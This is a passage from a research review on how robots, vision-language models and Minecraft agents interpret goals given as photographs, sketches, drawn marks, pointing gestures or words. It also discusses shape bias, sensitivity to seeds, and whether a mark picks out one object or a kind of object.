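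Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so any single agent's behaviour may be partly luck, given how much Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied. The averages over about 100 agents are more reliable.

### Children and image classifiers

Quine used his rabbit example to question whether words have determinate meanings. According to Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, developmental psychologists in the 1970s responded to the example by looking for the biases that let children learn words anyway. One of these is a preference for shape. In 1988, Barbara Landau and colleagues taught 2- and 3-year-olds a new noun for an object, and the children extended it to things of the same shape rather than the same size or texture.

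Children can acquire a preference for shape through training. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for categories defined by shape. After eight weeks, the children also used shape to extend new names for objects they had never seen. The result is close to Wittgenstein's claim that pointing works together with a particular training. It also means that children's agreement about what a word covers need not come from an innate bias.

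Ritter and colleagues gave a similar test to networks trained to classify photographs, six years before the maze study of seeds. They measured whether a network represented an object as more similar to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. A standard network matched objects by shape 68% of the time on photographs of objects from the children's experiments, and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. But the bias towards shape varied widely between networks that differed only in their seed, even though they classified photographs with nearly equal accuracy. It also fluctuated within a single network during training.

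For several years after that, most discussion was about texture instead of colour. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test using images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. Ordinary image classifiers mostly identified the object by its texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, did so in 70–80% of trials. People mostly go by shape, so researchers came to treat a preference for texture as a basic difference between human and machine vision.

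That conclusion now looks too strong, because much of the preference came from the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in these images. They often disagreed about the textures, and in some images the surface pattern had made the outline unrecognizable. When networks could answer with any category they had been trained on, they named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The original score counts only shape and texture answers, so a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time.

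Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 images, with separate pictures for shape and texture that people could readily identify. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which are larger and were trained on far more images, preferred shape. Training with language may also encourage a preference for shape, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that language guidance shifted a classifier from texture towards shape.

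### Teaching a new word to a vision-language model

The children's test works almost unchanged on vision-language models. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three models (versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude) pictures of toy blocks with invented names. If a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", a yellow cube could be a "dax" by shape or a "fep" by color. On average the models showed a moderate bias toward shape, though this varied with the model and the task.

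When Allen and colleagues described the blocks in words, the models relied more on colour if the description mentioned it first. Allen and colleagues suggest, much as Grice might have, that people usually mention what is relevant, so mentioning colour first may be a hint, whereas a photograph includes an object's colour whether or not anyone cares about it. If this is right, the models have learned to draw conclusions from what someone chose to say, as the intention view recommends. But the models could also simply be giving more weight to whatever comes first, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

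Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five models with 30 people. They invented names for 90 objects, some familiar and some new, and then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts or changing the surface. People and models rated from 1 to 7 whether the altered object could still have the same name. Both gave the lowest ratings when the object's structure had changed. Changing the colour or the background made almost no difference to most models' ratings.

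The models gave much higher ratings than people did to keeping the same name for an altered object. Halfway through the alterations, people's ratings for objects with missing parts or a deformed shape had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. When Tür and colleagues showed one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of unrelated objects, it gave a 6 in 30% of cases to the suggestion that both could have the same name. A model can therefore rank features by importance as people do but draw category boundaries in different places.

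These results somewhat support the idea that good learners converge on the same categories, since the models and the children both rely on shape. But the models may have learned this preference from people. The tests also don't show what a model would pursue. A robot built on a model that calls a yellow cube a dax might still reach for the yellow sphere.

### Robots that follow the scene

Many current robots run on vision-language-action policies, which are vision-language models trained to produce movements. These policies usually receive their goals in words, so tests on them show whether something visible can override an instruction. The tests provide weaker evidence about goal images because they don't show how a robot would interpret a photograph of the finished result.

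Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, left a simulated scene unchanged but gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible there. In one set of tasks, the same scene had been used for ten different goals in training, so the policy had needed the instruction to identify the goal. It carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, each target object had always appeared with its own arrangement of other objects. There the policy carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time and nearly always performed the task paired with that arrangement in training. Replacing the instruction with gibberish did not affect its success.

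A second policy, π0.5, behaved differently on the same scenes, so the examples alone did not determine the outcome. It followed the new instruction 28% of the time and the arrangement 30%, and completed neither task the other 42%.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a bias. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each task, so that the square alone identified the task. The policy never learned to use it. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. It had already learned to use instructions in earlier training, and they were enough to identify the task without the square. A network may therefore ignore a visible feature that predicts success if it can already use something else that does, although Langosco and colleagues'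 agents might suggest otherwise.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, compared several policies trained on the same demonstrations. Each of two tasks had its own camera angle in training, and the researchers then swapped the angles:

| Policy | Attempted the task that matched the camera angle | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% |
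| π0 | 99% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% |

SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 have the same design except for their vision-language model, so changing that model was enough to change which feature the robot followed. Even the vision-language model with the highest general scores produced a robot that often followed the camera angle. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time.

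Gerigk and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a cup on the left or the right as instructed. In training, the cup was purple for the left and green for the right. When the colours were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 went by colour in 17.5% of trials. When the purple cup had also always appeared with a blue towel in the background during training, the same design followed the visible cues in every trial. The two cues together had far more influence than colour alone, but the researchers trained only one policy for each condition, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

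Other tests have found that less obvious features can also make robots depart from the instruction. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, report that an object held near a robot's wrist camera can replace the target named in the instruction. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the robot's success rate without fixing this problem. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was always at the bottom during training. When the researchers moved it to the top and asked for it, the word "red" could still make the robot move down.

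An observer can call each of these a mistake because the instruction was clear. When the instruction is a marked photograph, the observer may find it much harder to tell which feature the robot should have followed.

### Testing large models for differences between runs

Nobody has repeated the maze study of seeds on a large vision-language model. Each seed would require training the model from scratch. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds even for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task, because that is expensive too.

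Chance still seems to affect which feature a robot policy follows. Gerigk and colleagues trained each policy in the camera-angle test three times. One variant, SmolVLA-VLM, followed the angle 17% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With three runs, this means that one run must have followed the angle about half the time and the other two almost never.

The most direct evidence on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, comes from small language models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 networks that differed only in their random seed on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to work out angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all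 outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed cities from both groups. The networks had done almost equally well in pretraining, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

Changing the seed for fine-tuning usually mattered much less. Yang and Park also trained two poor networks to copy a good one. Copying its answers didn't help, but copying its internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, so the networks differed in a way that wasn't visible in their ordinary answers. However, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found them largely consistent, apart from a few outliers. Neither study tested what a model takes as a goal.

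To test whether pretraining seeds affect which feature an agent takes as the goal, researchers could pretrain 20 vision-language models of moderate size on the same data with different seeds. They would then fine-tune each model several times to fetch objects ringed in a photograph, always using a red mug as the ringed object. They would keep the policies that fetched it equally well, ring a red mug in a new photograph, and place only a blue mug and a red bowl in the room. If the choice varied more between pretrained models than between fine-tunings of the same model, pretraining seeds would still matter. Repeating the test at two or three model sizes would show whether the variation shrinks as models grow.

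Twenty models would be enough to detect a common split. If one model in five took the bowl, testing 14 would give a 95% chance of finding one that did. It would take about 1,530 models to have the same chance of finding a preference as rare as the one for the white gem, which appeared in one agent out of 512. Fine-tuning a single public model many times would be cheaper, but it would miss the differences between pretraining runs, which mattered most in Yang and Park's networks.

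## Whether drawn marks leave less open than photographs

Robots can follow the background or camera angle in a goal photograph, so engineers have a reason to leave both out of the instruction. Several research groups have replaced the photograph with a line drawing of the result, or with arrows and strokes on a picture of the current scene. Their robots often did better with these marks than with photographs or words. But each group had trained its system on one notation, so the robot relied on that training as well as the marks to find the goal.

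### Too much in the picture, and too little

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) make the usual complaint in *RT-Sketch* that goal photographs show too much. They trained a robot on photographs of finished results and had it rearrange objects on a kitchen counter. It often kept adjusting objects that were already about right, which sometimes undid its progress or knocked things off the counter. When they added five to nine irrelevant objects, this happened in 67% of trials.

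A photograph can also show too little. *FoAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put an object on one layer of a closed locker. The object is visible in the first picture and gone from the last, which looks the same whichever layer the robot used. Two of the paper's simulated tasks also can't be told apart by the last picture, because a yellow block ends up out of view whether the robot picks it up or transfers it from one arm to the other.

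These complaints call for different remedies. Leaving out detail helps with the first, but a drawing of a closed locker is as ambiguous as a photograph of one. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore added words to the photograph. They compared four policies of similar design in simulation, with 50 trials of each task:

| Instruction | Locker tasks | Block tasks | Two-arm tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
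| Words | 32% | 71% | 33% | 0% |
| Photograph | 23% | 39% | 45% | 45% |
| Photograph and words | 51% | 81% | 36% | 11% |
| Photograph and words, with extra training | 85% | 91% | 86% | 66% |

Adding words to the photograph more than doubled success on the locker and block tasks, where the photograph was most ambiguous. But it reduced success on the new tasks, which used block colours the robot had not seen in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy with a photograph can compare pixels, whereas a policy with only words has no way to work out what a new word means.

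Extra training in predicting what the scene would look like at the end of the task raised success on the locker tasks from 51% to 85%, although the instruction was no clearer. A low score therefore doesn't show that the instruction was ambiguous, since the robot may have been bad at the task.

The same caution applies to their test with a real locker, where the robot had to use either the bottom or the middle layer. It succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with words alone, 12 with a photograph and words, and 14 with the extra training. A robot that never dropped anything but chose the layer at random would also succeed about 10 times.

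Liu, Wang and colleagues also had an image-editing model produce the goal picture from a photograph of the current scene and a written instruction, so that nobody had to perform the task just to photograph the result. When they asked for a test tube in the second hole of a rack, the model sometimes put it in the first or third, which gave the robot a precise picture of the wrong goal.

### Sketches of the result

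The robot in *RT-Sketch* is given its goal as a line drawing of the wanted scene. It learned from about 80,000 recordings of robot tasks, too many to sketch by hand. Sundaresan and colleagues drew 500 final scenes themselves and used the drawings to adapt a network that turns photographs into sketches. They ran this network on the last frame of every recording and trained the robot's policy to reproduce the recorded actions given the camera's view and the generated sketch. Some of the training goals were coloured sketches, edge-detected images or plain photographs, so that the robot could cope with different amounts of detail.

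They compared this robot with the one trained on photographs, which had the same design, and with RT-1, an earlier policy that takes its goals in words. They measured how many pixels the moved object ended up from its intended place, rather than success rates, and asked 62 people to rate the results from 1 to 7. On five of six basic skills, such as opening a drawer, the sketch robot did about as well as the others. The exception was standing a can upright, where the robots given sketches or photographs tended to put the can in the right place without standing it up, while RT-1 stood it up but placed it less accurately.

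The sketches helped most when the scene was cluttered. With the irrelevant objects on the counter, the average error was 4.8 pixels for the sketch robot and 8.0 for the photograph robot, and the sketch robot kept readjusting objects in only 13% of these trials.

Sundaresan and colleagues chose another 15 scenes because words would be ambiguous in them. In these scenes, the sketch robot's error was 4.5 pixels and RT-1's was 8.0. Some of the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" when there were several oranges. But "move left apple near orange" at least specifies which apple to move, and RT-1 performed poorly on it because its training hadn't included such phrases. Part of the sketch's advantage therefore came from RT-1's limited vocabulary.

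A sketch shortens the list of candidate goals by leaving things out. For the photograph with eight features, a black outline of the mug on its coaster would omit the mug's colour, the spoon, the lamp and the blind. If the robot takes each omission to mean that the feature doesn't matter, four features remain, which leaves 2^4 = 16 candidate goals instead of 256. But nobody can draw a mug from the side without pointing its handle somewhere, so the sketch includes a direction even if the person doesn't care about it. A black outline also can't show that the person wants a red mug. In words, they could ask for a red mug without mentioning the handle.

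### Arrows, circles and coloured strokes

*Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a notation for drawing on a picture of the current scene. A circle marks something to pick up, press or turn. An arrow starts where the robot should grasp an object, follows the path the object should take and ends at its destination. When a task has several steps, the marks for the first step are green, those for the second blue and those for the third pink.

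A vision-language model turns the marked picture into a written plan and a short program, with commands such as "move" and "grasp". A separate detector, trained on 2,000 pictures, finds the start, bends and tip of each arrow. A depth camera converts these points into positions in the room, and the robot arm moves through them in order.

On eight real-world tasks, the system succeeded in 87.5% of trials with an open model that Li, Gong and colleagues had trained on their notation, and in 82.5% with GPT-4o. The better of two systems that took instructions in words succeeded in 45%. On three simulated tasks, the marks led to success in 77% of trials, while a robot policy called Octo succeeded in 13% with goal photographs and 3% with words.

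These comparisons show that the whole system works well, but they provide little evidence about the marks themselves, because Octo differs in more than the instructions it receives. It controls the arm directly from camera images, without an arrow detector or a separate motion planner. Only Octo's own two scores compare instructions given to the same policy. With ten trials per task, those scores amount to four successes with one type of instruction and one success with the other.

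In *CrayonRobo*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use coloured strokes to describe a single contact between a robot's gripper and an object. A blue dot shows where to touch the object. Red and green lines show the directions of two of the gripper's axes, which together fix its orientation, and a yellow line shows which way to move after contact. For training, they had a simulated gripper try to move objects such as drawers, doors and laptop lids. They kept about 10,000 successful contacts and had software draw the matching strokes.

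With a two-fingered gripper, the trained model succeeded in 74% of simulated trials on familiar kinds of object and 72% on unfamiliar kinds. A rival method that draws the gripper's whole path, which Li, Xu and colleagues rebuilt because its code was not public, managed 57% and 52%. They tested other methods with a suction gripper:

| Goal given as | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
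| Coloured strokes | 80% | 79% |
| 3D scan of the wanted state | 55% | 39% |
| Words | 51% | 47% |

A trial counted as a success if the part of the object moved far enough. The scores therefore measure how well the robot could open a drawer or lift a lid much more than whether it could identify which of several goals a person had in mind. The strokes also give more information than the other instructions, because they specify how the robot should hold its gripper, which a person who asks for an open drawer usually leaves to the robot.

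### How much of the goal is in the drawing

Li, Xu and colleagues also gave their model a text with every picture. It explained what each colour meant and listed the position of the dot and the directions of the lines, because strokes that overlap can be hard to tell apart. They then measured what each part contributed:

| What the model received | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
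| Dot | 42% | 37% |
| Dot and red line | 55% | 50% |
| Dot, red line and green line | 70% | 68% |
| All four marks | 74% | 72% |
| The text for all four, without the drawing | 69% | 68% |

Removing the drawing lowered the model's performance by only four or five percentage points. Li, Xu and colleagues report no test with the drawing but without the numbers, so it is unclear how well the model could read the strokes alone. Drawing is still a convenient way for a person to enter the numbers, but software extracts them from the coloured pixels, so most of the work of reading the marks is done before the model receives them.

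Li, Xu and colleagues trained the robot further, without any marks, on its own successful attempts at opening a microwave and wiping a table. It then opened the microwave in 5 of 10 unmarked trials and wiped the table in 6 of 10, compared with 7 and 8 when someone had drawn the marks. In the unmarked trials, the goal came from its training. An engineer who tests such a robot only on tasks it has practised may therefore think it is following a mark that it is ignoring.

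The system that reads arrows instead has a model write the program and a detector supply the positions. In the real-world scenes, the open model trained on the notation described the task and its steps correctly only 38% of the time, but the robot using it succeeded in 87.5% of trials. Li, Gong and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes about what it saw didn't affect the program it wrote. The robot could therefore carry a lemon to the tip of an arrow even if its model had called the lemon something else.

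For a single movement in a scene that stays still, such an arrow leaves very little doubt about the goal. But suppose the arrow runs from the lemon to a spot beside a potato, and someone moves the potato before the robot starts. The person might want the lemon on the marked spot or beside the potato in its new position. The arrow fits both goals, and a system that only follows points will choose the marked spot. The arrow also doesn't show that it is an order, just as Wittgenstein's picture of a boxer doesn't show whether the viewer should copy him, and the robot obeys only because its designers decided to treat every arrow as an order.

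These systems cope with some variation in how people draw. Li, Xu and colleagues found that errors of 10% or 20% in the directions of the lines made little difference, though larger errors did. Sundaresan and colleagues had six other people make sketches, and the robot did as well with these as with the originals. However, they had traced photographs of the finished result, which a person giving a new instruction wouldn't normally have.

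Free-hand sketches, which the person drew beside the photograph instead of on top of it, worked less well than traced ones, with an average rating of about 4 compared with nearly 7. Given one free-hand sketch, the robot correctly identified the task as opening a drawer but chose the wrong drawer.

Unfamiliar marks are a harder case than untidy drawings. Sundaresan and colleagues assumed that sketches would contain no writing, scribbles or objects missing from the scene, which rules out most of the marks people add to explain a picture. None of the three papers reports a test with a mark outside its notation, such as a cross over something the robot should leave alone. Li, Xu and colleagues also did not swap the colours in their key to see whether the robot would follow the new one. Someone who has never seen their key might well draw a red line to show movement, and the robot would presumably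 use it to turn the gripper.

### Marks that nobody explained

General vision-language models might do better with unfamiliar marks, because they were trained on many pictures that people had drawn on for their own reasons. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, studied this in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They marked different things in a picture and had CLIP choose the one that matched the caption. A plain red circle directed the model to the region inside it better than the boxes, arrows and other circles they tried.

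Nobody had trained CLIP to do this. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi linked the effect to the model's size and its training data, so CLIP had probably learned the custom from pictures in which people had circled things. This fits Wittgenstein's view that people understand a sign because it has a regular use.

But the circle also triggered what Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi call problematic biases. These might arise because people often circle something in a photograph when it is suspicious or wrong, and a model trained on their pictures may learn to associate a circle with trouble as well as with a location. The model could then take a circle around a mug to mean that something is wrong with the mug, when the person only wants the robot to fetch it.

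Researchers soon used marks to help models that could answer questions. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) reported that GPT-4V located things much more accurately when the regions of a picture were marked, for example with numbers. A model can then refer to "region 3" instead of describing where something is. But numbering every region doesn't pick one out, so the person still has to say which region they mean and what should happen to it. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) introduced a test with 303 questions about marked pictures and gave an example in which GPT-4V got an object's location wrong.

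Models from 2024 and 2025 could read more complicated marks. Li, Gong and colleagues gave three of them the robot notation, with guidance in the prompt but no further training, and checked whether they named the task and planned the steps correctly. They drew the marks in a casual style and in a neater one with regular circles and triangular arrowheads:

| Model | Casual drawing | Neat drawing |
|---|---|---|
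| GPT-4o | 57% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 53% |

Li, Gong and colleagues recommend the neat style because its average is slightly higher (80% compared with 74%). But GPT-4o's results raised that average, and the other two models did better with the casual drawings. A person who learned to draw for one model might have to draw differently for another.

Even changes to a marker's style that should make no difference can affect a model's answers. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025), Feng, Lian and colleagues tested nine models on questions about marked points, such as which of two is closer to the camera. When they repeated the questions with 16 other marker styles, accuracy changed by as much as 21 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout judged distance better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but worse when they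 were blue.

Feng and colleagues found that the size of the marker and the position of its label usually mattered more than its colour or shape, and that no style was best for every model. Newer models have since replaced those they tested and may be less sensitive to marker style, but a high score with one style is weak evidence that a model will understand marks drawn by a stranger.

### Pointing with a hand

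A pointing hand in a picture is harder to read than a drawn ring, because the model has to work out where the finger points in three dimensions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tested this with pictures from the point of view of someone wearing smart glasses. Most of the pictures came from a simulator, and eight volunteers collected the rest in places such as shops, homes and zoos. The questions included "How do I use this?", which the model could answer only after identifying the object.

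| Answered by | Simulated pictures | Real pictures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 55% | 67% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 31% | 29% | 30% |

Li, Gao and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Most often, the model had either chosen something right beside the finger or ignored the gesture and chosen something conspicuous. In one picture, a person points at a white jacket, but both models chose a brown one that appears closer to the finger because of the camera's perspective.

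Mentioning the gesture in the question didn't reliably help. On the simulated pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when asked about "the object I am pointing at" and 60% when asked about "this". On the real pictures, its scores with the two wordings were almost the same. If the model could interpret pointing but had missed the hand, one would expect the explicit wording to raise its score.

The two sets of pictures also have different definitions of the right answer. In the simulator, software draws a line from the fingertip to the target and discards the picture if anything blocks it. This is close to Quine's ostended point. For the real pictures, the volunteers said aloud what they were pointing at, so the right answer was what they meant. If a volunteer's finger had been slightly off, as in the cases Kaplan and Reimer disagreed about, the intended object would still have counted as correct.

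Training on the simulated pictures raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the real pictures from 58% to 72%. Its score on the simulated pictures rose more, from 58% to 81%, and Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that people's pointing is more complicated than the simulated kind.

Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, gave a model more direct help by estimating the positions of 21 points on the hand in each video frame and passing them to the model along with the frame. The largest version of their system answered 68.1% of questions about real videos correctly, 5.4 percentage points more than InternVL3-14B, an open model of similar size. In their opening example, a person points at two black pots, and both GPT-4o and a large Qwen model answered that the pots are different colours.

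All these tests cover the thing someone has marked or pointed at. They cover what the person wants done with it only where Li, Gong and colleagues had already given the model a notation for that.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare photographs, drawn marks and words fairly, researchers would have to use the same goal for each. They could show volunteers a film of the desired result, including anything that ends up out of sight, and explain which parts matter. Each volunteer would then instruct the robot with a photograph, a drawing or a sentence, without first learning a notation. In *RT-Sketch*, one person drew most of the test sketches and had the considerable advantage of knowing what kind of sketch the robot needed.

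The same robot should receive all three kinds of instruction, ideally through one policy trained on the same recordings with each kind of goal. Sundaresan and colleagues came closest. Their sketch and photograph policies differed only in the goals they were trained on, but their language policy needed a different design.

The choice of tasks can decide the result, because arrows suit tasks with a particular path, photographs suit exact arrangements, and words suit tasks where something is hidden in a closed locker. An average over all the tasks would mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers had included, so they should report each kind separately. They should also include scenes in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, and record which goal the robot pursued as well as whether it succeeded. This would distinguish a robot that drops the mug on its way to the right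 coaster from one that delivers the sugar bowl instead of the mug.

Feng and colleagues recommend averaging results over several styles of mark and publishing the unmarked images with the positions of the marks, so that others can redraw them. A robot test would also need more trials than usual, because with 10 or 20 trials of each task, a difference of one or two successes means very little. Researchers would need about 290 trials with each kind of instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%.

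Studies should also test combinations of marks, photographs and words, because people rarely use just one. For example, someone might circle a mug and write "middle shelf" beside it. The circle identifies the mug and the words specify where it goes, so neither would be enough alone.

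## Whether a mark picks out one object or a kind of object

A person who circles one sheep in a picture of a field could want that sheep, any sheep, or whatever is standing in that spot. Suppose the circled sheep has wandered off and another has taken its place. An agent looking for that particular sheep has to go after it, one looking for any sheep can take the nearest, and one going by the spot takes the new sheep. If the farmer has since sold the circled sheep, only the agent looking for that particular sheep should come back with nothing.

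Nobody specified for the Minecraft agent ROCKET-2 whether a mark means one object or a kind of object. A person masks an object in their own view of the game world, and the agent has to act on that object from somewhere else. Cai and colleagues also gave it goal pictures from other worlds, so the marked object did not exist in the agent's world.

### Marking an object from another viewpoint

*ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier agent that received the mask on its own current view. In one of the 12 tasks, the agent had to kill a sheep in the right-hand pen, and killing one in the left-hand pen counted as failure. With a person placing the masks, ROCKET-1 succeeded in 95% of trials across all the tasks, compared with 19% for an agent that took its instructions in words. However, the sheep task tests whether a mask can pick out a place better than it tests whether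 a mask can pick out an individual animal, because an agent that killed any sheep in the right-hand pen would pass.

ROCKET-1 didn't have to keep track of its target, because SAM-2, a program that follows an object through a video, could redraw the mask on every frame. Without this tracking, the agent's success rates on two tasks were 84% and 82% when it got a new mask every 3 frames, but 0% and 3% when it got one every 30.

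ROCKET-2 needs far fewer masks, and the person can draw them from a different position. In one run, a person marked a hay bale behind a house when the agent could see only the house. The agent went round the house and found the bale. In another run, the agent went to the marked one of two similar trees, apparently by using the surroundings. Cai and colleagues inspected the network and found that it matched landmarks in the agent's current view to the same landmarks in the person's view.

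The training recordings encourage reading a mark as one particular object. Every mask in a clip covers the same object, so any frame with a mask can serve as the goal picture for the whole clip. The marked object is therefore always present in the agent's world, and it is the one the player went on to use or approach. No clip shows a player settling for a lookalike or giving up because the object is missing.

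However, the clips seldom separate an object from its location. For training, Cai and colleagues cut them into segments of 128 frames, about six seconds of play, so a sheep can't go far within a segment and a house doesn't move.

In ROCKET-1, a mask marks the object and a separate code specifies what the agent should do with it. When Cai and colleagues instead encoded the type of interaction in the mask, success fell from 91% to 72% on a hunting task and from 78% to 69% on a mining task. They suggest that a plain mask lets the network apply what it learns about recognizing objects to every interaction.

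The code has no setting to distinguish "this one" from "one like this". What a player wants depends on their purpose. Any crafting table will do for making a tool, but someone who asks for a chest usually wants the one with their things in it.

### What imitation alone does not teach

ROCKET-2 learns partly by imitation, which means predicting what the human player did next. Cai and colleagues found that this wasn't enough, so they had the network predict two more things on every frame: whether the marked object is visible, and where the centre of its mask falls in the current view. The training loss, which the network learns to reduce, is

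L = −Σ [log P(a_t) + log P(v_t) + log P(p_t)]

where a_t is the player's action at time t, v_t is whether the object is visible and p_t is its position. The sum runs over all the frames in a clip.

They compared three versions of the agent on walking to a house in a village, mining an emerald and opening the left-hand chest:

| What the agent learned to predict | Average success | Range across the three tasks |
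|---|---|---|
| Actions | 65% | 52–78% |
| Actions and visibility | 71% | 63–83% |
| Actions, visibility and position | 94% | 85–100% |

A likely reason is that a player's actions are weak evidence of which object the player wants. Someone crossing a room towards two chests presses the same key for either one until they are nearly there, so a network can predict most of the actions without identifying which chest the mask covers. The target's position, however, depends on which chest is meant in every frame that shows both.

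Reference is therefore hard to learn from behaviour alone, at least with this network and this amount of data. The extra information came from SAM-2, which identified the pixels that belonged to the same object in every frame. Quine's linguist had to work out which native expression meant "is the same as" before asking about "gavagai", whereas SAM-2 gave the agent the equivalent information.

The experiment didn't test position without visibility, and its success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that opened the wrong chest from one that failed to open the right one. Cai and colleagues mention that ROCKET-2 sometimes stopped one step short of its target when the two views were very different.

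The scores may also overstate how well the agent understands a mark made on an image from another viewpoint. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* that the goal picture in their benchmark was the agent's own first view, which they replaced at fixed intervals.

ROCKET-2 scored much lower on harder tests. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) generated about 100,000 tasks in which the person's view could differ greatly from the agent's. ROCKET-2 succeeded in 7% of them on average, and reinforcement learning raised this to 28%. The agent earned its reward when the simulator detected a change in the marked object itself, so breaking an identical block nearby should have earned nothing. This kind of training favours the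 individual object much more directly than imitation does.

### A goal picture from another world

Cai and colleagues then gave ROCKET-2 goal pictures from worlds other than the one it was in. One showed a house from the sky, an angle absent from training. The agent explored its own world and found a similar-looking house. Another picture showed a player in a savanna placing a dirt block to build a bridge. The agent, which was in a forest, stacked blocks underneath itself for a while and then began to build sideways, but never completed a proper bridge.

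Cai and colleagues think the agent was trying to infer what the picture meant. These were illustrative runs, without success rates, and other explanations are possible. An agent that explores for long enough may come across a house whatever picture it has. It may also have learned to stack blocks from its training recordings, since Minecraft players often do this to climb. A useful control would put the agent in the same forest with the same blocks and a picture of something else. If it still stacked the blocks, the picture of the bridge had little to do with the stacking.

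If the pictures did guide the agent, the same mark picked out an individual tree in one setting, a type of house in another, and, with the bridge, an activity rather than any kind of object. Nobody had told the agent to treat these pictures differently.

The agent may have used one rule throughout: find the best match for the marked object and its surroundings. When the surroundings match, they distinguish the marked tree from a similar one. When nothing in the surroundings matches, the agent has only the object's appearance to go on, so it picks a similar house. An agent with this rule might also go to the similar tree if someone had cut down the marked one. That would be easy to test, and it matters because the person may have wanted only the marked tree.

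If the player's intention fixes the goal, whether the agent is right to choose a similar house depends on what the player meant. A player who knows that the pictured house is in another world can only want one like it. A player who has loaded the wrong saved game wants the original, and would rather learn that it isn't there. ROCKET-2 receives the same picture and mask from both players, so these inputs don't show which house the player wants. A household robot that also accepted similar objects might go to the wrong flat to collect its owner's coat and return with a neighbour's.

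### This chair or a chair

Researchers who build robots that find things in buildings have mostly dealt with this ambiguity by defining success explicitly. In a common task called ObjectNav, the goal is a word such as "bed", and the robot may stop at any bed. Earlier tasks that used a picture as the goal usually required the robot to reach the place where the picture was taken.

In *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed a task in which the robot must find the exact object in the picture. If the picture shows a bed, stopping at another bed counts as a failure. In their example, someone who wants a robot to check whether a laptop is on their desk shows it a picture of the desk. The robot should go to the desk, not to where the photographer stood, since people can photograph the same desk from many places.

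Krantz and colleagues also set rules for which pictures are clear enough to identify an object. At least 70% of the object's observable surface must be in view, and the object must fill a minimum share of the frame:

share of frame > 0.0232 × observable surface area + 0.02

If the area is measured in square metres, a plant with 1 square metre of surface must fill about 4% of the picture, and a couch with 5 square metres must fill about 14%. Of 5,347 objects in the training homes, 3,667 had at least one picture that passed. *OctoNav* (2025) uses a simpler rule that requires the object to fill more than 20% of the frame.

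These rules ensure that a picture shows one object clearly, but not that the object looks different from others. Pictures of four matching dining chairs could all pass, and the robot could not tell from a close-up which one the person meant. Krantz and colleagues acknowledge that identifying something as generic as a toilet may require seeing its surroundings.

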